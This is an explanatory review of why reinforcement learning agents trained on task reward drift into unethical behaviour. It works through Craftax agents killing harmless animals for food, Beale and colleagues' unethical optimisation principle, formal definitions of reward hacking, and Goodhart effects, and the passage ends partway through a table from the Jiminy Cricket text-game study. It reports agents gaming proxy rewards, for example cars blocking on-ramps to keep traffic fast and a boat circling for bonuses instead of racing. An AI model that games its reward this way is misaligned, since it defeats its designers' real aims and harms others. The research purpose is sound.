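# Avoiding unethical behaviour in reinforcement learning agents in open environments

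## What does it mean that an agent can learn any behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers have used it to play backgammon and Go and to control robots. The designer supplies the reward and the agent finds the behaviour, so nobody has to know in advance how to win at Go. But some of the behaviour that earns the most reward may harm others, and nothing in the method rules it out. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how machines behave towards people and other machines, have worked on this ethical problem with growing interest since about 2020. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, call reinforcement learning agents rational in the narrow sense that they are efficient at reaching goals somebody has specified.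 This kind of rationality becomes less adequate as agents gain autonomy and ability.

### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A negative reward is a penalty. An episode is one run from start to end. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and training changes this policy.

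The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

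"Markov" refers to an assumption: the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, and the route by which the agent arrived makes no difference. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode with $T$ steps is the total reward, discounted if $\gamma$ is below 1, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

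$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[G].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%, so the agent tends to favour quick rewards. Under this formula, an animal's death along the way affects the choice of policy only if it changes $R$ or the states that follow.

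A new agent has no information about which actions earn reward, so it has to try them. The simplest scheme is to pick a random action with some small probability and otherwise take the action that looks best so far. Random actions occasionally lead to behaviour the designer never considered. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) reports a case from early work on a simulated ecosystem. Movement was supposed to use up the creatures' energy, but the formula had a sign error. The creatures quickly learnt to travel backwards in tight circles, as fast as they could, and so gained energy without eating.

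Exploration can produce skills that earn no task reward. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that received only an exploration bonus for playing *Craftax-Classic*, a small survival game used as a research test bed. The agent still unlocked achievements, and more than agents using rival exploration methods did.

### Closed tasks and open environments

A board game such as chess is a closed task, even though it has more positions than anyone could list, because its rules fix every legal move, the result (win, draw or loss) covers everything the designer cares about, and no legal move hurts anybody. Bailey contrasts well-defined tasks of this sort, such as getting the highest score in a game or putting an object in a given place, with open environments. In an open environment there is no clear task to complete, several influences act on the agent at once, and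 new phenomena may appear at any time. The designer cannot list in advance what an agent may learn to do, and so cannot rule out the harmful behaviours one by one.

The full version of Craftax (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a practical example. It is a fast survival game with nine floors, which the program generates afresh for each episode. The agent gathers wood, stone and ore, builds tools, looks for food and water, sleeps and fights. It has 43 actions and sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares, so strictly it faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a memory of earlier steps helps. Of the 19 kinds of creature, 16 attack the agent, while cows, snails and bats never harm it.

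Craftax is only partly open by Bailey's standard, because it has a fixed list of actions and a fixed scoring system. But the scoring covers a small part of what can happen there. An agent can hoard wood, wall itself in with stone, farm or hunt, and its score depends little on which of these it does.

The agent earns 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, depending on difficulty, the first time it completes each achievement in an episode. It also gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point of damage. Completing every achievement earns 226 points, which matches the 67 achievements in the paper's list, although its main text gives 65. Eating a plant and eating a cow earn 1 point each, while eating a snail and eating a bat earn 3 each. A perfect score therefore requires killing at least one of each harmless animal, and an agent that refuses gives up at least 7 points.

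Later kills earn no achievement points, but they can still increase the agent's reward indirectly, because it has to eat. According to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), the agent can relieve its hunger by eating fruit or killing a cow. Farming means finding a sapling, planting it and returning when it is ripe, and discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after the wait. A cow has three health points, never fights back, and lives on the surface where the agent starts. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) uses this choice as an ethical dilemma, with farming as the acceptable way to eat. Its unconstrained agent, trained only on the game's own reward, killed a harmless animal in 95% of episodes.

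Hostile creatures complicate any simple rule against violence. According to *SCALAR* (2026), an agent must kill eight orcs on the first dungeon floor before it can enter the next one. A ban on all killing would keep the agent on the first floor, so a usable standard has to distinguish acceptable killings from unacceptable ones.

### What the claim covers

A policy maps each state to probabilities over actions, and $\Pi$ is the set of all policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches $\Pi$ without first excluding any policies, even those in which the agent kills cows. For any policy that picks one action in each state, some reward function makes it optimal, such as one that gives 1 point whenever the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. In this sense an agent can learn any behaviour that the environment makes possible, including cruel behaviour.

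This claim describes what the method permits, but actual training runs fall well short of it. A run has a finite number of steps, and the agent learns only from what it happens to experience. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes an agent trained on every goal in a long list for Craftax-Classic. After a billion steps, it made a wooden pickaxe every time and a stone one in 91% of attempts, but never an iron one. More training helps, but unevenly. The agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained for ten billion steps in the same game and completed almost every achievement, but it found a diamond in only 35% of episodes and still struggled to eat plants. In the full game, Matthews and colleagues' best-scoring agent ignored eating plants, and ten times as much training barely raised its performance.

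Plants matter here because they are the harmless source of food. Training first reaches the part of $\Pi$ that is easy to find by chance and quickly rewarded, and there is no general reason to expect that part to be the ethical one. In Craftax it seems to be the unethical one, because killing for food is easier to learn than farming. A rule against killing therefore means the agent must learn the harder way to get food.

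An agent's failure to learn some harmful skill so far is not very reassuring either, because the policy is still in $\Pi$, and a longer run, better exploration or a different reward may lead to it. Matthews and colleagues saw how much the reward matters while they were designing the game. When every achievement was worth 1 point, their agents usually died soon after entering the dungeons, so they learnt to stay out. The designers then made the harder achievements worth more. Under the revised scoring, most of the standard agents in *SCALAR* enter the dungeon in 80–95% of runs, although that paper attributes this partly to the small surface map, where even random wandering often leads to the stairs.

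### What counts as unethical

Researchers in this area use "unethical" in several senses. The easiest to measure is breaking a stated norm, meaning an explicit obligation, permission or prohibition. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a line of work in which researchers stipulate a set of norms and call behaviour "immoral" insofar as it breaks them. This criterion is clear, and anyone can count the breaches, but the result depends heavily on which norms the researchers stipulate. In a vegan version of Pac-Man, which two research teams have used, eating a ghost is wrong because the experimenters declared it wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik think it far from obvious that this approach captures what philosophers mean by morality.

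Another meaning is harm to others. Knoks and Slavkovik start from a definition by the philosophers Floridi and Sanders, who count anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent. Such an agent need not understand what it does or deserve blame for it. Some readers will find this definition too broad because it includes simple programs and simple animals, but people can still sensibly judge the effects of a very crude agent as harmful, and they have good reason to want fewer such effects.

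*An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) gives an economic definition. A strategy is unethical when there is a risk that stakeholders would penalise it, for instance with fines or boycotts, if they later understood that someone had used it. A profitable strategy can therefore be unethical in this sense even while it stays hidden.

These meanings often agree, but not always. An agent that gathers more wood than a conservation rule allows has breached a norm, even if no creature in the game is worse off. An agent that kills a cow where no rule protects cows has done harm without breaching a norm. Stakeholders may punish harmless behaviour or overlook harm to those who cannot complain. In most experiments, researchers state a standard and count violations, meaning acts or outcomes that the standard forbids. The count can be exact even if the standard is poor.

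Poor performance is different from unethical behaviour. An agent that dies of thirst or never finds a diamond has failed at its task without wronging anyone, and a highly skilled agent may do far more harm than a clumsy one. Accidents are harder to distinguish from unethical behaviour because an agent has no declared intentions to consult. The best available test is whether the agent's policy would lead it to do the same thing again in the same situation because doing so earns reward. A cow's death during random early exploration is little evidence of this, but if a trained agent kills in 95% of episodes, the killing is not accidental.

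Researchers do not always keep these distinctions. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a systematic review of the field, found that most papers never state their ethical standard explicitly. Many of the test cases were also hard to tell apart from general work on safety or on learning preferences. One involved a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes. Others used grids with forbidden squares, but avoiding a square is an ethical achievement only if something morally important depends on it.

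### Where the standard comes from

Someone has to supply the ethical standard, and machine ethics classifies designs by how they do it. In a top-down design, people write it as explicit rules or principles. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes the underlying assumption that humans already know enough about ethics and only need to translate that knowledge into a program. Designers can then draw on existing moral philosophy, such as Kant's categorical imperative. Engineers can also check formally that the program does what it should, which *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) counts as an important strength. However, explicit rules often work poorly in complicated situations that depend heavily on context. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) makes this point about language models, but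 open environments also contain many such situations.

In a bottom-up design, the machine learns the standard from examples or experience. Delphi, for example, is a language model that learned from 1.7 million human moral judgements. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains that verifying a purely learned system gives only probabilistic results, which depend on quite strong assumptions. Hybrid designs combine learning with a stated ethical theory. A machine might learn from data how good or bad various outcomes are, then apply the theory to those values to make a decision. However, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns that some methods which combine ethical reasoning with learning do not guarantee that the agent will respect a principle when breaking it brings a much higher reward.

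Reinforcement learning doesn't fit these categories neatly. A designer may set the rule against killing cows from the top down, while the agent learns by trial and error how to live without killing them. Vishwanath and colleagues class most work in the field as bottom-up and some as hybrid, but it helps to ask separately who sets the standard and how the agent learns to meet it.

Designers answer those two questions in three main ways. Some put the standard into the reward by subtracting points for each violation, so harmful behaviour lowers the return. Others keep it separate as a constraint, a limit on violations that the policy must meet no matter how much reward exceeding it would bring. Others train an ethical utility from people's demonstrations or judgements, a function that scores the agent's behaviour by the standards those people appear to hold.

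## Why does reward maximisation lead to unethical behaviour?

An agent trained on task reward alone is indifferent to any harm that the reward leaves out. Training searches for the policy with the highest return, and harmful policies may be far more common among high-return policies than among policies in general. If one policy in a hundred were cruel, an agent that picked at random would pick a cruel one only 1% of the time, but an agent trained to maximise reward could end up with one much more often. One formal argument estimates how much more common harmful policies are near the top of the ranking. Another shows that a designer can almost never write a simpler reward that is safe to maximise.

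### The unethical optimisation principle

Beale and colleagues imagine a firm that lets a program choose its commercial strategy. One of their examples is car insurance, where a strategy is a rule that turns a customer's data into a price. In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several insurers quoted higher premiums for a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than for one called John Smith, with every other detail the same. A rule that discriminates by name may look profitable until regulators, courts or customers find out.

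The program sees an apparent return $A(s)$ for each strategy $s$. If the strategy is unethical, stakeholders may later impose a cost $C(s) > 0$, which the program knows nothing about. For an ethical strategy $C(s) = 0$. The true return is

$$T(s) = A(s) - C(s) + Q(s),$$

where $Q(s)$ covers ordinary forecasting errors. The program picks the strategy with the highest $A$, so the hidden cost has no influence on its choice. A reinforcement learning agent is in a similar position when its reward leaves out the death of an animal.

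The argument uses three quantities:

- $\eta$ is the share of available strategies that are unethical.
- $p_U$ is the probability that the chosen strategy is unethical.
- $\Upsilon$ (capital upsilon) is the unethical odds ratio, which compares the odds of an unethical choice under optimisation with the odds under random choice:

$$\Upsilon = \frac{p_U}{1-p_U} \div \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

If $\Upsilon = 1$, optimising is no riskier than choosing a strategy at random. If $\Upsilon = 10$ and 5% of strategies are unethical, the odds of choosing an unethical one at random are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Optimisation multiplies these odds by ten, to 0.53, which gives $p_U = 0.53/1.53$, or about 35%. If a regulator cuts the unethical share to 1%, $p_U$ falls to about 9%, which is much lower but still nine times the unethical share.

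According to Beale and colleagues' principle, an AI maximising its return is "disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy" unless its objective sufficiently accounts for the hidden cost of such a strategy.

### How a small advantage wins

The size of $\Upsilon$ depends on how the apparent returns of ethical and unethical strategies differ. Beale and colleagues assume that $T - Q$, the return after subtracting the hidden cost, has the same distribution in both groups. Since $A = T - Q + C$, unethical strategies look better on average by the mean hidden cost. The hidden cost also varies among unethical strategies, so their apparent returns usually vary more. In the model, these two advantages are a higher mean, $\Delta$, and a spread larger by a factor of $1+\gamma$.

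Small advantages in return can make the top strategy likely to be unethical, even when most strategies are ethical. If 1,000 of 10,000 strategies are unethical and all returns follow the same bell curve, the best ethical strategy will typically lie about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the best unethical one about 3.1. The ethical group leads by 0.6 only because it has more strategies. Raising the mean return of the unethical strategies by $\Delta = 0.5$ standard deviations nearly closes that gap. Widening their spread by 20% has a similar effect, raising 3.1 to about 3.7. In simulations of this case by Beale and colleagues, the top strategy was unethical 41% of the time with the higher mean alone, 54% with the wider spread alone, and 87% with both.

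With 100 million strategies in the same proportions, the ethical group's lead shrinks to about 0.4 standard deviations, which is less than $\Delta$. Very high values are extremely rare in a bell curve because its tails are thin, so having nine times as many strategies adds less and less to the ethical group's best result as the total grows. Luck also matters less. The unethical advantage stays the same size, so $p_U$ tends to 1 as the number of strategies grows, for any fixed share $\eta$, however small. It does so slowly, because $\Upsilon$ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of strategies.

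Fat tails change the result. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a return exceeds $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\nu}$, and a smaller $\nu$ means a fatter tail. The limits are then

$$\Upsilon \to (1+\gamma)^\nu, \qquad p_U \to \frac{\eta(1+\gamma)^\nu}{1-\eta+\eta(1+\gamma)^\nu}.$$

The higher mean $\Delta$ no longer affects the result, because the best returns and the gaps between them keep growing until a fixed bonus makes no difference. Only the wider spread matters. With $\nu = 7$, a spread 5% wider gives an odds ratio of about 1.4, and a spread 50% wider gives about 17. If 5% of strategies are unethical, $p_U$ is about 7% in the first case and 47% in the second.

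The claim in the paper's summary that $p_U$ tends to 1 unless returns are fat-tailed is slightly too general. Its appendix shows that when returns follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is thinner than a Pareto tail but fatter than a bell curve's, a higher mean return for unethical strategies is not enough to make $p_U$ tend to 1. Their returns must also vary more. If returns have a ceiling and it is higher for unethical strategies, one of them will almost certainly have the highest return in a large enough strategy space. Craftax resembles this last case, since an agent that spares every harmless animal can't reach the maximum score.

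### Do unethical strategies pay more?

The assumption that the two groups of strategies are equally good before the hidden cost is questionable, because plenty of harmful behaviour is useless. For example, an agent that attacks everything it sees wastes time and gets hurt, so it is unlikely to rank first. If unethical strategies had a lower mean and no wider spread, $p_U$ would tend to 0 by the same mathematics.

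When returns follow a bell curve, a wider spread eventually outweighs even a lower mean. The principle would still hold if most harmful strategies were worthless but a few were very lucrative, as seems to be the case in many open environments. Beale and colleagues also suggest that somebody could presumably tweak any ethical strategy to make it more profitable and unethical. This is a guess, though a reasonable one wherever the ethical rule forbids something useful.

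A bigger problem is that the basic model treats each strategy's return as an independent draw. Two policies that differ in one state out of thousands will earn almost the same, so a space of billions of policies may contain only a few thousand that are really different. Beale and colleagues illustrate this by joining 1,001 random values with straight lines. The resulting curve has infinitely many points, but its high values are roughly independent only at points one or two units apart, so for the purposes of the theorem it contains at most about a thousand strategies. Since $\Upsilon$ grows slowly, a small effective number of strategies can keep $p_U$ well below 1, though not necessarily small, as the simulations with 10,000 strategies show.

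The model also assumes that the program tests strategies at random and keeps the best, but reinforcement learning improves one policy step by step, which favours policies that are easy to reach. In Craftax this favours harmful behaviour, because killing a cow is easier to learn than farming, though in other environments it could favour harmless behaviour. Beale and colleagues describe their model as deliberately oversimplified, and its percentages are not forecasts for any particular agent. It does show that a low share of harmful strategies gives little protection against an optimiser choosing one.

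They also suggest inspecting the highest-scoring strategies first, because unethical ones are concentrated there. However, the share of unethical strategies found this way can understate the risk that the winning strategy is unethical. In the simulation where the winner was unethical 87% of the time, only 39% of the top 200 strategies were.

### What counts as reward hacking

The second argument starts from the reward used in training, which is usually a proxy reward, a substitute for what the designer wants, because designers rarely write down everything that matters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, informally describes reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonuses and ignored the race.

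Reward hacking and unethical behaviour are different things, since the boat hacked its reward without wronging anyone. They coincide when the designer's real aim includes an ethical standard that the proxy leaves out. An agent that kills cows for food is hacking its reward only if the designer cares about cows. If an insurer cares only about profit, a discriminatory pricing rule may be what it wanted rather than a reward hack.

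Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if moving from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and an increase in the proxy return can never reduce the true return. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same return when one has a higher true return.

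Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans, but some of the proxy's values are wrong. The numbers in the table are for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The kitchen alone never outweighs a room that the proxy counts |
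| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1; bedroom and kitchen score 0 and are worth 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom score 2 and are worth 2.5; kitchen alone scores 1 and is worth 3 |

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer can leave details out of a reward as long as all the omitted details together matter no more than any single included one. This condition is demanding for ethics, because a reward that omits many small harms fails it if those harms together matter more than the least important thing the reward includes.

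### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Even the safe proxies in the table are safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. In the first row, the proxy ignores the kitchen. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else is worth 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time is worth 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so the pair is hackable.

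Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their proof relies on visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ at step } t), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

Again, $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the second equation, a policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so return is linear in the visit counts. Each policy is then a point in the space of visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in that space along which return rises at a constant rate.

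Stochastic policies, which choose actions with probabilities, fill a solid region of this space. A small change to the probabilities of a policy inside the region can move it in any direction the environment allows. If two rewards point in different directions, some change will raise the return under one and lower it under the other. Suppose the proxy counts task points and the true reward also subtracts 5 points for each cow killed. A small change that adds 0.02 expected points and 0.01 expected cow deaths raises the proxy return by 0.02 and lowers the true return by 0.03. The two rewards therefore rank the old and new policies in opposite orders, which meets the definition of hackable.

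Two kinds of reward cannot be hacked. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so it neither misleads an agent nor helps it learn. An equivalent reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. When all stochastic policies are allowed in an environment with finitely many states and actions, every unhackable pair of rewards is provably either equivalent or includes a trivial reward.

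Skalse and colleagues show that their theorem still applies to the set of policies whose return is within a small distance of the best, and to the set of policies that are almost deterministic, because each set still contains a solid region. The problem is therefore not limited to bad or erratic policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result differently, by comparing the gradients of the two returns (the directions in which each rises fastest as the policy changes). If the gradients point in different directions anywhere in the solid region, a small change to the policy produces the reversal. If they always point the same way, the two rewards must be equivalent.

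This second proof also covers agents that learn inside a world model, a learned simulation of their environment. Even if the reward is correct, when the model's errors about the consequences of actions change the ranking of policies at all, some policy will look better than another in the model but be worse in reality. Long horizons make this problem severe. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. To guarantee that no policy looks more than one point better than another in the model while being more than one point worse in reality, the model's probabilities for the next state can be off by only about 0.0001.

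### When only finitely many policies are allowed

The theorem fails if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, because the policies are then separate points with no solid region in which to take a small step. Skalse and colleagues showed that in this case every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided only that the list contains at least two policies with different visit counts.

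*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one straight line. With exactly two policies, any non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so a non-trivial proxy must either agree with the true reward completely or reverse it completely. No such proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. The same is true of any number of policies on a line, because the sign of a single number determines the whole ranking. With at least three policies off a common line, the original proof works. It gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops when two policies that used to differ first become equal, which gives a proxy that has lost a distinction without reversing one.

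This existence result is of limited help to a designer, because finding the safe proxy requires starting from the true reward, which the designer couldn't write down. The safe proxy may also be hardly any simpler than the true reward. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a simplified reward could treat two of the policies as equal, but making three equal always made all four equal. A limit on violations narrows the set of allowed policies, though usually not to a finite list.

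### Rewards that leave out what people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how much harm a bad proxy can do, which hackability does not measure. They focus on one common mistake, a reward that includes only some of the things people value.

In one model, the world is described by a list of attributes that people want more of. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. For example, a platform that recommends content affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20.

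Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is very hard to measure. Suppose the designers therefore reward only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system will end with about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. If it started with 3 of each rewarded attribute and 6.4 of each omitted one, a total of 18.8, everyone might be pleased at first, because the early changes bring the four attributes closer to balance. The total falls later, as the system keeps taking attention away from diversity and well-being.

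Their first theorem generalises this by showing that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which omitting a single attribute is enough to make the outcome arbitrarily bad. First, increasing any attribute far enough must eventually sacrifice more value than it adds, which happens when extra units become less valuable or require more resources. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

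The floor matters a great deal in an open environment such as a game world. The world contains a limited number of animals, so the loss can't grow once they are all dead. The model also assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always frees something the agent can use. Killing a cow gives the agent food, but killing an animal that is out of its way and earns no reward gives it nothing. The theorem is therefore most relevant to harms that give the agent resources, time or points.

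Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify changes that remove the problem in their model. If the agent has to keep every omitted attribute constant, gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. But this requires knowing what those attributes are, and in an open environment nobody knows them all. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

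Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that evaluations will omit more aspects of quality as agents gain abilities. They model an agent that divides limited effort between many aspects, only some of which anyone checks, and puts too little into the unchecked ones. Each new tool adds one aspect, and some pairs of tools add another because combining them can go wrong in new ways. If one pair in ten interacts, 10 tools give 14.5 aspects on average and 100 tools give 595. An evaluator who checks one aspect per tool would cover 69% of the aspects with 10 tools and 17% with 100.

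The same growth is plausible for actions in an open environment, where an agent can combine wood, stone, fire and animals in many ways. But Wang and Huang assume every aspect needs its own check, whereas a general check, such as counting dead animals, can catch harm from combinations nobody foresaw. Their result is a strong argument against listing forbidden behaviours one by one, but a weaker one against measuring harmful outcomes directly.

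### Does training find the bad trades?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the specified reward while lowering the true reward, but not that an agent will make that change. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts reversals too small to matter and policies that no training run would come across. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, yet a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would be enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable.

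Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward goes wrong. They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random ones, and paired random true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true return rose at first and later fell in 19.3% of experiments, which they call common but not universal. The theorem alone might suggest a much higher rate, although random rewards in tiny environments may be a poor guide to the rewards that people design. The measure also misses some failures, because a true return that rises throughout can still end far below the best possible, or include serious harm that other gains outweigh.

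Karwowski and colleagues' explanation uses the same geometry of visit counts. The region of possible policies has flat faces and sharp corners, and optimisation moves along its boundary towards the corner where the proxy return is highest. If the proxy and true rewards point in roughly the same direction, early optimisation raises both returns. Later, the boundary leaves fewer ways to keep raising the proxy return, and the remaining ones may lower the true return. Stopping early can therefore help, and they derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true return.

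Another reply is to define hacking by what optimisation produces. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

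$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

This definition excludes absurd proxies and trivial reversals, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, self-driving cars in a traffic simulator earned reward for a high average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds correlate with shorter journey times. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

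Optimising the proxy without restraint led to a lower true score than the base policy's in all five environments tested. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, the true score fell from about −73,000 to −599,000. These results show that reward hacking is more than a theoretical possibility. They don't show how often it happens, because at least three of the five environments were already known examples of reward hacking.

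The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for straying from the base policy. If the proxy has correlation $r$ with the true reward, then for any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy might visit,

$$g_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{proxy}}$ are the policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy return, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The $\chi^2$ term measures how far the agent's visit counts have moved from those of the base policy. The true return is sure to improve if the proxy gain is larger than the penalty for moving away from the base policy. With a penalty of this general kind, the best agents beat the base policy in all five environments.

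Whether this approach prevents unethical behaviour then depends on the base policy. If the base policy already kills cows in most episodes, an agent that kills just as many isn't reward hacking by this definition, and keeping the agent close to the base policy will preserve that behaviour.

Penalising an agent for departing from a base policy can fail when the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy as true utility plus an error, and measures the departure with KL divergence, a widely used measure. If the error has a thin tail and is independent of true utility, optimisation can still raise true utility without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, some policies score arbitrarily well on the proxy but have hardly more true utility than the base policy, because their high scores come from rare, enormous errors.

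This is compatible with Beale and colleagues' finding that fat tails reduce the danger, because in that case the returns of ethical and unethical strategies both have fat tails, so an ethical strategy can also earn a very high return. When only the unethical strategies have the fatter tail, their model leads to the same conclusion as *Catastrophic Goodhart*, that in a large enough strategy space the best-looking strategy is almost certainly unethical.

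## What have agents done when only success was rewarded?

Researchers first looked for unethical behaviour in small agents that learned to play text games, and later in language models, whose training now includes a great deal of reinforcement learning. They found agents breaking rules, cheating (getting credit for a task without really doing it) and harming others. These do not always occur together, since an agent can cheat on a puzzle without hurting anybody.

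An agent's misbehaviour is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused it. A language model may have picked up the behaviour from the human text it learned from, or may be copying other agents around it. To show that reinforcement learning is the cause, an experimenter has to compare agents that had different amounts of this training or were rewarded for different things.

### Text adventures with moral labels

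*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) adapted 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command. Each game takes a person several hours, and together the games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. The player earns points for solving puzzles and making progress.

To label the games, a group of students learned the language Infocom wrote them in and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked the lines where something morally significant happens. Because the labels are in the code, they apply to any action an agent takes, even one no player had tried before. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted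 theft 1. The students labelled an act as immoral if it was bad in some respect, even if other considerations might justify it, so the labels include some acts that most people would not condemn.

The games' scoring often conflicts with these labels. Expert walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions, yet 17.2% of their point-scoring actions were immoral. One game gives points for killing a lizard gruesomely, while another gives none for helping an old man.

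The main agent, CALM, has two parts. GPT-2, a small language model trained further on walkthroughs of other text games, proposes commands. A second network learns from the game score to estimate each command's Q-value, the return it will lead to, and this estimate guides the choice. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested an agent that chose among the same kind of proposals using a network with random weights. Comparing the two agents gives an idea of what training on reward added.

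Agents started at five points in each game, from the beginning to 80% of the way through an expert's route. In the table, immorality is the total severity of an agent's immoral acts towards others in one episode, and progress is the share of the remaining score that the agent earned.

| Agent | Immorality | Progress | Immorality per 1% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
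| CALM, trained on score | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CALM with a learned moral filter | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| CALM with a filter using the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

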